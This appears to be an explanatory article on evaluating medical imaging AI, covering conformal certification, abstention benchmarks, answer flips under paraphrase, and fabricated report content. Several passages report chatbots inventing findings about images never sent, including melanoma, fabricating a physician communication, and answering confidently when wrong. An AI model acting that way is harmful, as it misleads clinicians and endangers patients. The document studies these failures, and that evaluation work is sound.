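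The guarantee matters in breast screening, for example. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) built a classifier to pick out mammograms that no radiologist needs to read. The classifier does one narrow task, although its frozen encoder learned from mammograms and text. During training, the method repeatedly recalculates the threshold for dismissing a mammogram and penalises the classifier whenever a cancer scores close to that threshold.

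The external test applied a classifier trained on American and Australian mammograms to 4,797 screening cases from Newfoundland, 119 of them with cancer. The researchers reset the threshold on a separate set of Newfoundland cases, aiming to send 98% of cancers to the radiologist. The classifier dismissed 12.95% of cases, and the 99% upper bound on the share of cancers among them was 1.06%. These figures imply one cancer among about 621 dismissed cases, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 15. An otherwise identical classifier with ordinary training missed the 98% target, although the two had almost the same AUC (0.721 and 0.718).

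Only 2.5% of these women had cancer, so a program that called every mammogram normal would meet a 5% error limit while missing every cancer. For a rare disease, the hospital has to set a separate limit on errors among sick patients.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, work out how little an overall guarantee says about them. Their method, conformal prediction, gives each patient a set of possible outcomes and guarantees that the set will contain the true one at a chosen overall rate. If the overall error allowance is α and a share π of patients have the outcome that matters, the guaranteed rate for those patients is only

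1 − α / π

or zero if that is negative. In their group of lung cancer patients, 22.8% had the outcome. With α at 10%, the guarantee for those patients is 56%. Out of 1,000 patients, the method may be wrong about 100, and all 100 could be among the 228 who matter most.

This problem occurred in the narrow risk model they audited. After they corrected its scores for the local share of patients with the outcome, fewer patients needed human review, partly because the model cleared some who later had the outcome. A hospital that tracked only its workload and the overall guarantee would have seen an improvement.

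The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each outcome, but this requires enough sick patients among the labelled cases. The minimum is 1/α − 1, where α is the allowed error rate: 9 patients at 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. With fewer, the method can't clear anyone. Li and colleagues had so few labelled patients with the outcome that separate thresholds sent nearly everyone back to a person.

Certifying a rare finding, like measuring sensitivity to it, can take thousands of labelled scans, and the hospital would need enough positive scans for each of Pillar-0's 366 findings. If it certified each finding with 95% confidence, it could expect as many as 18 of the 366 certificates to be wrong. Higher confidence would require still more labelled scans. This burden comes from the number of tasks and would be the same with 366 narrow detectors.

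### When the certificate no longer applies

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) explains that the guarantee for a narrow detector of lung nodules no longer holds when the cases drift, and that restoring it requires knowing what kind of drift has occurred. A change in how radiologists agree on what counts as a nodule is enough to make the detector's results unreliable.

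The screen may show no sign of the problem. *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) examines a narrow task, outlining retinal blood vessels, on three collections of photographs from different cameras and populations. The certificates were meant to limit the share of vessel that the program missed, but they failed when the photographs came from another site.

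Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a hospital must repeat labelling and certification after a change of scanner, patients or style of question, and broad models are not exempt. The style of question matters only for models that take questions, so a radiologist who starts typing longer questions could invalidate a chatbot's certificate but not a pneumothorax detector's.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method for medical foundation models that also needs labelled local cases. StratCP accepts the model's confident answers while keeping their error rate within a set limit, such as 5%. It refers the remaining cases to a doctor with a list of possible diagnoses, rather than just marking them "uncertain". The list contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%.

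### Choosing to say "I don't know"

A model that answers in words can also decline a case itself, without the hospital setting a threshold. RadLE 2.0, a July 2026 benchmark from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India, tests this on 200 radiology cases. The 16 models, including general-purpose and medical-pretrained ones, had to give a diagnosis with a confidence score from 0 to 4, and could answer "I don't know".

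The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test in which a right answer given with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer given with high confidence loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

The maximum works out at 10 points per case. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering at full confidence earns an average of

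10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 10 × (2p − 1)

so it pays to answer whenever p is above 50%. A hospital would probably want a stricter limit. If the lower confidence levels simply scale the gain and the loss together, the best strategy is also to use only full confidence or "I don't know", and the levels in between never help.

Models with the same total score can behave very differently. A model that answered all 200 cases at full confidence, with 138 right and 62 wrong, would score 760, and so would one that answered 76 cases correctly and passed on the other 124. The second model would be much easier to use safely.

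RadLE 2.0 ranks models separately on accuracy and on handing over cases. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, close to the radiologists, while Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to leave to a person. The open-weight and medical-pretrained models did worst. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

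This is direct evidence that medical pretraining doesn't teach a model when to decline a case. It is weaker evidence about breadth, because the test included no narrow tools, and the differences between the general-purpose models show that developers can improve how well models decline cases. The ranking will also soon be out of date. The best score by a general-purpose model on the first version of the test rose from 30% to 51% in about two months, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

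A hospital can also look for uncertainty that a model doesn't express. Han, Shin and colleagues, in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, put each of 94 multiple-choice cases to four commercial general-purpose models 20 times. They scored each option by

(number of times chosen × average stated confidence) / 20

Han and colleagues tested a confidence measure that multiplies the share of runs in which a model chooses an answer by its average stated confidence in that answer, then takes the highest score. If a model chooses option A in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80%, and option B in the other 8 with 90%, A scores 48 and B scores 36. This measure separated right from wrong answers better than repetition or stated confidence alone, with an AUC of 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.767 for GPT-5. For GPT-4o, it was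 the only measure that was statistically significantly better than chance. The method requires 20 runs per case, and the AUCs are imprecise because the study included only 94 cases. It did not test a narrow model.

### The cases a person receives

Passing a case on helps only if the person reads it better than the model would. The total error rate is

coverage × error among accepted answers + (1 − coverage) × the person's error on the rest

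In the opening example, a threshold of 0.80 leaves 300 scans for the radiologist. If the radiologist gets 5% of them wrong, the total error is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 5%, or 5%, half the model's 10% error rate when it works alone. But a model that chooses the right cases to hand over will send the radiologist the difficult ones. If the radiologist gets 20% of those wrong, the total error is 9.5%, hardly better than the model alone.

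People can be overconfident on such cases too. גואטה (2026) reports in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* that professionals in an Israeli study were right only about 37% of the time on difficult X-rays but remained very confident. The radiologists in RadLE 2.0 also earned less than half of the available points. A hospital that certifies only the accepted answers therefore leaves out the cases most likely to go wrong.

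### Unsuitable images

Some images should not get an answer. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) reports that when radiologists were asked how software should present its results, one suggested four labels in place of percentages: "highly confident", "cautionary", "uncertain" and "non-diagnostic". A sharp film with a doubtful shadow is uncertain and needs a second opinion, whereas a badly blurred film is non-diagnostic and needs to be retaken.

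A narrow classifier can't tell a normal image from an unsuitable one unless its developers add a separate check. A pneumothorax detector still calculates a score for a knee film, and if that score is low, the radiologist sees "no pneumothorax", just as for a healthy chest. A blurred chest film might give the same result when a lung has collapsed, because the blur hides the lung's edge.

Classifiers that choose between diseases also have trouble with diseases missing from their list. The softmax formula, which turns their raw scores into probabilities, uses only the differences between the scores. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 for three diseases give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −5, −6 and −7, even though a patient with the lower scores may have none of the three. A detector that scores every finding separately can give all of them low scores, but that result looks the same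 as one for a normal scan.

The separate check can be as simple as software that rejects a film if the file's header lists the wrong body part, view or age, much as the weld inspectors' program checked brightness and position. A more general check measures how much an image differs from the training images and rejects it if the difference is too large. These checks also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films are unsuitable, and a check catches 95% of them but wrongly rejects 2% of the good films. It will reject 95 unsuitable films and 198 good ones, so staff will find nothing wrong with about two out of three rejected films and may start to ignore the warnings.

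A generalist model that answers in text has an advantage here because it can report that the image shows a knee, is too blurred, or shows a disease nobody asked about, but it may not do so. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the images in their questions with blank ones, the five general-purpose models lost 60.9% of their correct answers. On the multiple-choice questions of GMAI-MMBench, accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to the 23.8% expected from guessing. If the models had often refused to choose, accuracy would probably have been well below that, so they seem mostly to have picked an answer even though there was no scan.

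The models' confidence scores did little to identify answers that didn't depend on the scan. The researchers also swapped the scans in 5,000 questions for unrelated everyday photographs and looked at the answers that never changed. These were less accurate than the others, so a good confidence measure would have scored them about 1.7 points lower out of 100. Only one of the nine measures, in which the model judges whether its own answer is correct, scored them significantly lower, by 1.4 points. Two of the four probes scored them about 2 points higher, and retraining BICR on medical questions didn't fix the problem. A threshold on these scores would therefore let through many answers that the model could have given without the scan.

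Blank images and holiday photos are easier to recognise as unsuitable than a poorly positioned chest film, but these tests also asked for an answer and gave the models no special reason to reject the image. A prompt that says the model can reject the image might work better, and a hospital could measure this by adding films known to be unsuitable to its test set.

The suitability check is harder to define for a generalist model because it depends on the question as well as the image. A clear chest X-ray can be used to look for a pneumothorax but not a torn knee ligament. With a chatbot, somebody therefore has to check that each image is suitable for the question submitted with it.

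## Answers that change with wording or do not depend on the image

A narrow classifier receives an image and nothing else, so its score changes only if the image or the program changes. A vision-language model also receives a question, which users can word however they like, and many of these models choose their words partly at random. In symbols:

narrow classifier: answer = f(image)

vision-language model: answer = g(image, wording, chance)

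The wording of a question can change a model's answer when nothing about the patient has changed, and it can reveal so much about the answer that the model does well without using the image.

### The same question in other words

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured the effect of wording with 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote several paraphrases of each question, such as "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" for "Is there a pneumothorax?" A second language model removed any paraphrase that could have a different yes-or-no answer from the original on some chest X-ray, leaving 92,856. A third model gave the same verdict on 458 of 500 question-paraphrase pairs, so perhaps one paraphrase in twelve doesn't mean quite the same thing as the original question.

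A flip occurs when a model answers "yes" to one wording of a question and "no" to another wording for the same image. Across nine vision-language models, between 3% and 37% of paraphrases produced a flip, depending on the model. The table gives the rates for five of these models.

| Model | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B with extra training | 4.2% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B (2025) | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
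| MedGemma-27B (2025) | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| CheXOne (2026) | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM (2023) | 36.8% | 27.0% | Not given |

These percentages are shares of paraphrases, and the share of questions with at least one flip is higher. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, a question with three paraphrases would have a 27% chance of at least one flip (1 − 0.9³).

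Breadth doesn't explain the differences. CheXOne reads only chest X-rays, yet on the Boston films it flipped twice as often as MedGemma-4B, which covers four branches of medicine. Training helped more than size. The extra training in the top row adjusted about 0.1% of MedGemma-4B's parameters and reduced flips in all three countries. MedGemma-27B, almost seven times as large, was less steady than MedGemma-4B in Boston and Spain.

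A hospital can partly predict from the type of rewording whether a model's answer will change. Replacing a word with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, and rearranging the sentence changed 10% to 15%. Rewordings such as "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%. Within these types, prediction is much harder. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how similar each paraphrase was to the original question and found a correlation of only −0.09 between similarity and changed answers, so similarity accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

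A hospital can use flips to find some of a model's errors without labelled films, because when rewording a yes-or-no question changes the answer, one of the two answers must be wrong. It could ask each question in three wordings and pass the case to a radiologist whenever the answers differ. This check would miss any error that the model repeats in every wording.

### Formal and casual questions

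Sadanandan and Behzadan traced some of MedGemma-4B's answer flips to a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. One feature was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart) and almost inactive for "Big heart?" When this feature was active, the model was more likely to answer "no".

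To test whether the feature caused flips, the researchers removed its contribution to the change in 158 clear cases. This fully reversed 23 of the flips and, on average, undid about 45% of the shift in the balance between "yes" and "no", so other causes must account for the rest. Switching the feature off for every question reduced the flip rate on Boston films from 15.6% to 10.8%. Both rates are higher than the 6.7% in the table because this experiment used a larger set of questions, apparently from before the paraphrases were fully filtered.

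Formal wording therefore acts much like a higher threshold on a detector, since it produces fewer positive answers. The developers of a pneumothorax detector choose and test its threshold, whereas a doctor who types a more formal question to MedGemma-4B makes a "yes" less likely without knowing it.

When the researchers converted every question to "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", MedGemma-4B's flip rate fell only to 12.4%. The model ran without randomness, so identical questions about the same film should have received identical answers. The conversion presumably left some differences in wording, perhaps in the name of the finding. These differences come from the open text box, which a generalist model doesn't have to have. A product with a button for each finding would remove them all. The developer's choice of wording would still affect which answers were wrong, but testers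 could measure that effect once, as they do for a threshold.

### Repeated runs

Commercial chatbots can also give different answers to exactly the same question. In August 2026, the PSF-Med (2026) leaderboard added results for newer general-purpose models, using the 500 questions from each country that had caused the most flips. The testers also asked GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, each original question twice.

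| GPT-5-mini's changed answers | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, second run | 7.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Different wording | 11.2% | 2.4% | 5.1% |

More than half of GPT-5-mini's apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be chance. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer reduces this random variation, but it does not correct for a wording that pushes the model towards "no" every time.

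Newer models did not reliably give steadier answers. Across the three countries, GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 5.9% of paraphrases. Among the 2026 models, the rate was 5.7% for Kimi K3 and 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason first didn't help, as its rate was 8.4% with reasoning off and 9.5% with it on. Nobody repeated the original questions for these three models, so it's unclear how much of their rates is due to wording and how much to chance. The questions were also chosen because they were troublesome, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary ones.

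*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compares two generations of chatbots on 106 multiple-choice questions with images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 were more accurate than GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 but still scored more than 20 percentage points below expert neuroradiologists, who averaged 91.5%. The newer models' answers were not always more consistent from run to run.

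A chatbot's average score can stay the same even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 questions right in each of two runs, but the 30 it gets wrong are completely different each time. Its answers to 60 questions have switched between right and wrong, but a tester who compared only the totals would conclude that the chatbot was perfectly stable.

### Steady answers from unused images

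A hospital that chooses the model that flips least may choose one that misses more disease, because a model that answers "no" to everything never flips. GPT-5-mini came close to doing this on the Vietnamese films in PSF-Med. The right answer to all 500 questions was "yes", but the model gave it only 4.2% of the time, and it flipped on 5.1% of paraphrases. GPT-5.6 Sol flipped on 17.7% of paraphrases but identified 35.8% of the findings.

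Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether steady answers came from the image by replacing it with a plain grey rectangle or another patient's film on a set of Boston questions. With the grey rectangle, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before 85.0% of the time and MedGemma-4B 66.4%. With another patient's film, MedGemma-27B changed 19.6% of its answers and MedGemma-4B changed 30.8%. The larger model had changed its answers less often when these questions were reworded (9.4% against 18.2%), and Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that this was partly because it relied less on the film.

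That would mean developers have to trade consistency against use of the image, but the evidence for such a trade-off is thin. The experiment used 2,499 Boston questions about whether a finding was present, while the filtered benchmark has only 956 of them. On the filtered paraphrases, MedGemma-27B flipped more often in Boston than MedGemma-4B (see the first table), even though it seems to use the film less. In a further check on 200 Spanish films, 41% less of a model's attention was on the diseased area when it flipped than when it didn't. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a network uses, but this result suggests that using the right part of the image goes with steadier answers.

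Raw agreement can also mislead. With another patient's film, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to 92.8% of the Vietnamese questions, which looks like proof that it ignored the image. However, it answered "yes" to only 4.2% of the questions with the right film and 5.0% with the wrong one. Two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would agree 91.2% of the time, because nearly all of them are "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

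kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.016/0.088, or about 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two sets of answers therefore agreed only slightly more than their shared tendency to answer "no" would produce by chance.

Accuracy with and without the film is easier to interpret, as long as the benchmark contains both "yes" and "no" cases. For this measure, the leaderboard's figures are more reliable than the original paper's, because earlier scripts recorded "yes" as the right answer to every question.

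| Model | Boston, with and without the film | Spain, with and without the film |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4%, 55.0% | 80.4%, 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.6%, 44.4% | 87.6%, 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | 62.8%, 62.8% | 71.6%, 73.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly benefited from the film. Without it, the model answered "no" to most questions, a fairly cautious default. Claude Opus 5 used the film, but on these unusually difficult questions it was no more accurate with the film than without it. Seeing the Boston films changed its answer on 132 of 478 questions, 66 times from wrong to right and 66 times from right to wrong. Showing it another patient's film lowered its accuracy from 63.8% to 56.2% in Boston and from 72.0% to 57.6% in Spain.

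In the Spanish results, GPT-5-mini scored 83.0% without any films, while answering "no" every time would have scored about 60%. The difference must have come from the wording of the questions, probably because some findings are nearly always present in the collection and others nearly always absent.

A hospital can run the swapped-film test on its own scans without labelling them, by counting how many answers change. It should also repeat some questions with the right film to find out how many answers change even without a swap.

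### Descriptions of images nobody sent

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked chatbots from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without attaching any. On average, the chatbots described details of the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that testers commonly include in prompts, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

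The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without providing any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, and sometimes the model gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often than those two outcomes combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could therefore be told it showed melanoma.

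This failure is easy to foresee and prevent, because the software around the model can check that an image has arrived before it sends the question. That check won't help if the image is blank or belongs to someone else. In PSF-Med's tests without films, Claude Opus 5 declined to answer 22 of the 500 Boston questions, and the two OpenAI models answered all the ones the testers could read.

Wording affects even these image-free answers. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* covers a test in which GPT-5.1 answered the same questions with two different prompts. One gave no hint that the image was missing, while the other mentioned this and asked for a best guess. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when asked to guess, although it had the same information about the case both times. Developers who check a benchmark by asking a model to guess will therefore underestimate how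 many questions it can answer without images.

### Questions that give away the answer

Asadi and colleagues measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Four general-purpose models each averaged between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. Results on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

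The mirage score makes models look less dependent on images than they are, because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and 50% without them, which is no better than guessing. Its mirage score would still be 71%.

Other researchers ran six stress tests on five general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, using case questions from the medical journals JAMA and NEJM. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy in the first five tests. The questions in the second, third and fourth tests were chosen because answering them required the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

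| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the images (JAMA) | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 1. Remove the images (NEJM) | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 2. Remove the images from questions that need them | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| 3. Reorder the options, with no image | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| 4. Replace all four wrong options, with no image | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| 5. Substitute an image that fits a wrong option | 83.3% | 51.7% |

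The second test shows that questions which seem to need an image can still contain clues to the answer. The fourth shows that many of the clues were in the original wrong options, since without the image GPT-5 did no better than guessing once those options were replaced. GPT-5 was also able to use the image, since the same replacement raised its accuracy to 90.9% when the image was present. Its accuracy presumably rose because the new options fitted the image badly.

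In the fifth test, a model that relied on the image should have switched to the option the new image supported, but GPT-5 often didn't. The sixth test examined the models' written reasoning. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model has read the scan.

By contrast, the older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images in the second test, far below guessing, because it mostly refused to choose an answer. On a leaderboard, these sensible refusals would count as failures, which gives developers a reason to train the model not to refuse.

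In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection of almost 700,000 questions about chest X-rays. On the test questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The text-only model's score is strong evidence against the benchmark, because it shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove a model used the X-rays. It is only weak evidence about whether the multimodal models used them. The text-only model had learned patterns in this particular set of questions, which the radiologists had no chance to do, and it would be of no use to a hospital with its own films and questions.

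Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. The Decoder reports that this removed 74% to 77% of the questions from three benchmarks. Chance explains part of that, because three models guessing independently on four-option questions would get 58% of them removed even if every question needed the image.

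The cleaning also makes the remaining questions harder than average, since every model answered them wrongly from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 23.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of its ability on ordinary questions. The models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks, so the original and cleaned scores might lead a buyer to choose different models.

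Images contribute more in some tests than these results suggest. Wu et al (2026) tested ten models on patients' clinical histories alone, then added key images that radiologists had selected. Scores rose by 20% to 139% for all ten, though the averages stayed below 1.5 out of 3. When the researchers supplied whole scans instead of the selected images, scores fell by 5% to 31% for all eight models they could compare. The benefit a model gets from a scan can therefore depend on someone first picking out the right slices.

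### Image changes and updates in narrow models

None of these experiments included a narrow model. A pneumothorax detector has no question to reword and no text to take clues from, but it can still score well by relying on the wrong part of the image, such as a chest drain.

The closest equivalent to rewording a question is changing something in the image that shouldn't matter, and narrow models can fail this test too. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors relied on the left and right markers in the images, and Yajnik and colleagues' cancer classifiers lost much of their accuracy under worst-case noise and file compression.

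A detector's score shows how close each answer is to changing. Suppose a hospital runs a detector with a threshold of 0.35 on 1,000 films, and 40 of them score between 0.33 and 0.37. If exporting a film in another file format moves its score by less than 0.02, only those 40 answers can change, and the hospital can list them. The hospital first has to measure how far the scores move, and a change it hasn't tried, such as new image-processing software, could move them further. A chatbot that writes only "no" doesn't show the user how close its answer is to changing, though developers can calculate this from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

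Retraining can change a narrow model's answers even if its accuracy stays the same. For two versions of a yes-or-no detector,

share of films with different answers = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and b is the share of films that both versions get wrong. If each version is wrong on 10% of films, they could disagree on anything from none of the films to 20% of them. Because of underspecification, the usual accuracy test can't tell the developer which.

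Choi and colleagues trained five nnU-Net programs on different selections of the same eye images, and the overlap in the programs' failures implies an average correlation of about 0.74. If two versions of a detector each had a 10% error rate and their errors were that strongly correlated, they would disagree on about 5% of films. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure for a detector could be well above or below it because outlining part of the eye is a different task from detecting a disease. It still suggests that a narrow tool's answers can change about as often after one update as a fairly steady chatbot's do after a rewording.

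A narrow tool with fixed parameters, though, changes its answers to stored films only when somebody installs a new version. The hospital can first run both versions on the same few thousand films and have a radiologist read those on which they disagree. A chatbot's answer can change from one question to the next, and a new version can also respond differently to wording. On PSF-Med's difficult questions, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol would have reduced the flip rate on the Boston films from 11.2% to 8.9% but more than tripled it on the Vietnamese films.

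As with a narrow tool, users cannot change the scores of a generalist model with fixed outputs by rewording a question. Pillar-0, for example, takes a scan and returns 366 scores without a prompt. An update could still change any of those scores.

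## The kinds of error each model can make, and who catches them

A model with fixed outputs can make only the kinds of error that testers can list in advance. A pneumothorax detector can miss a pneumothorax or flag one that isn't there. Pillar-0 can do the same for each of its 366 findings, which makes 732 kinds of error, and a tester with enough labelled scans can count how often each occurs. A model that writes reports can make these errors too, and it can also put a finding on the wrong side, attribute it to the wrong disease, or compare the image with an earlier one that nobody supplied.

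| Error | Pneumothorax flag | Detector that marks four findings | Report writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a finding it covers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports a finding that is absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the wrong place or side | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a real finding the wrong cause | No | No | Yes |
| Contradicts itself | No | No | Yes |
| Invents an earlier scan or a measurement | No | No | Yes |

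The table leaves out diseases that a model doesn't cover. In the earlier example of a film with a pneumothorax and several nodules, a pneumothorax detector that flags the film makes no error, but its output doesn't indicate the nodules. MedGemma reported only one possible nodule, which was an understatement but might still lead a doctor to order a CT scan. A hospital can plan for the detector's gap by having a radiologist read the whole film, but if nobody does, knowing in advance that the detector doesn't cover nodules won't help the patient.

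### Six errors in GPT-5's reasoning

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of general-purpose chatbots into types. In August 2025 they gave five chatbots 50 difficult cases, each a single X-ray, CT or MRI image with one agreed diagnosis and no patient history. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and GPT-5, the best chatbot, scored 30%. Setting GPT-5 to reason for about six times as long raised its score by one percentage point.

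Those scores are now out of date. In November 2025, Datta and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases. It scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs, making it the first general-purpose model to outscore the trainees. The error types are still useful, and the researchers illustrated each with an example from GPT-5's written reasoning.

| Type | Example |
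|---|---|
| Under-detection | Missed a swollen ureter bulging into the bladder |
| Over-detection | Reported many cysts in the same patient's normal kidneys |
| Wrong location | Saw a cyst in the central chest but not that it was inside the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder |
| Premature conclusion | Settled on a brainstem disease from one feature and stopped |
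| Summary contradicts findings | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the film normal |

Datta and colleagues also describe patterns that resemble human biases. In one case GPT-5 identified two abnormal connections between bones in a foot but reported only one, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis. Whoever writes the prompt can prevent that error. The researchers don't say how often each type of error occurred. A chatbot's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

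Some of these errors take more work to catch than others. A careful reader or a program can spot a summary that contradicts the findings without opening the image. To check a reported kidney cyst, a radiologist has to look at the kidney. Missed findings take the most work to catch because someone has to search the whole image, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A detector that only flags films can't produce a contradictory report, but it can still miss findings.

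### Errors in drafted reports

In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three chest radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients without telling them who or what had written each one. For each patient, five medical vision-language models each wrote a report from a single frontal film, without patient history or earlier films. The sixth report was the one the hospital's radiologists had written at the time.

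In the table, "invented content" means anything that one frontal film can't show, such as a patient's history or a change since the last film. An "unacceptable miss" is a clinically significant error that the rater considered inexcusable. The percentages are shares of the ratings.

| Report writer | Invented content | Unacceptable misses | Clear language | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% | 10 |
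| Hospital radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 78.1% | 5 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 78.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 88.4% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 88.0% | 32 |

Breadth doesn't explain how often these models invent content. MAIRA-2 writes only chest X-ray reports, yet it invented content about three times as often as the much broader MedGemma. AIRead's results show that a free-text model can almost eliminate this error. These results call for some caution, because the study lists AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, among its affiliations, and trainees wrote most of the hospital's reports before March 2024. The raters could also have guessed from its length that a 275-word report came from a machine.

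Software can catch some fabricated statements without analysing the image. For example, if the model received no earlier film, software can remove any sentence that claims a comparison with one. Other fabrications are more dangerous. For a 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax, MedVersa's report described a communication with a physician, although the model had no information about one. A doctor who read that might assume that somebody had already passed on the news.

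Clearer writing did not mean greater accuracy. Raters found the language clear more often in Lingshu's reports than in the radiologists', but Lingshu's reports had three times as many unacceptable misses. Its report on the 26-year-old omitted the pneumothorax.

*RadMatch* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, although it uses deliberately planted errors. Four radiologists reviewed the altered reports and logged 1,582 errors. Of these, 57% were hallucinations (added findings), 14% were errors in how certain the report sounded, and 9% were omissions. Wrong locations, comparisons and measurements each made up 2% to 6%. The radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations clinically insignificant.

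In practice, AI-drafted reports seem to omit findings more often than they invent them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of AI-written preliminary chest X-ray reports, in which reviewers noted missed findings in 18.5% of ratings and false findings in 11.3%. The rates for radiologists' reports were similar, at 17.8% and 9.7%.

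The *RadMatch* figures also roughly show how well people find errors when that is their only task. The radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If everything they logged was a planted error, they found between 60% and 84% of the errors in the reports with five to seven.

Reviewers don't always agree on what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists marked corrections to reports by MAIRA-X, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. For 80% of the corrections to the AI's reports, only one of the three had asked for the change. Agreement was slightly lower on reports written by people. An error rate from a single reviewer therefore depends partly on who that reviewer is. Many studies don't use human reviewers at all. In *Vision–language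 foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) checked 13 studies of medical vision-language models and found that only four had involved human experts in the evaluation.

### Following a narrow tool's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Most imaging experiments on it involve narrow tools or simulations of them.

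In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten breast screening readers in the UK's National Health Service as they assessed 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial detector from Lunit. On the cancers that the detector missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the detector.

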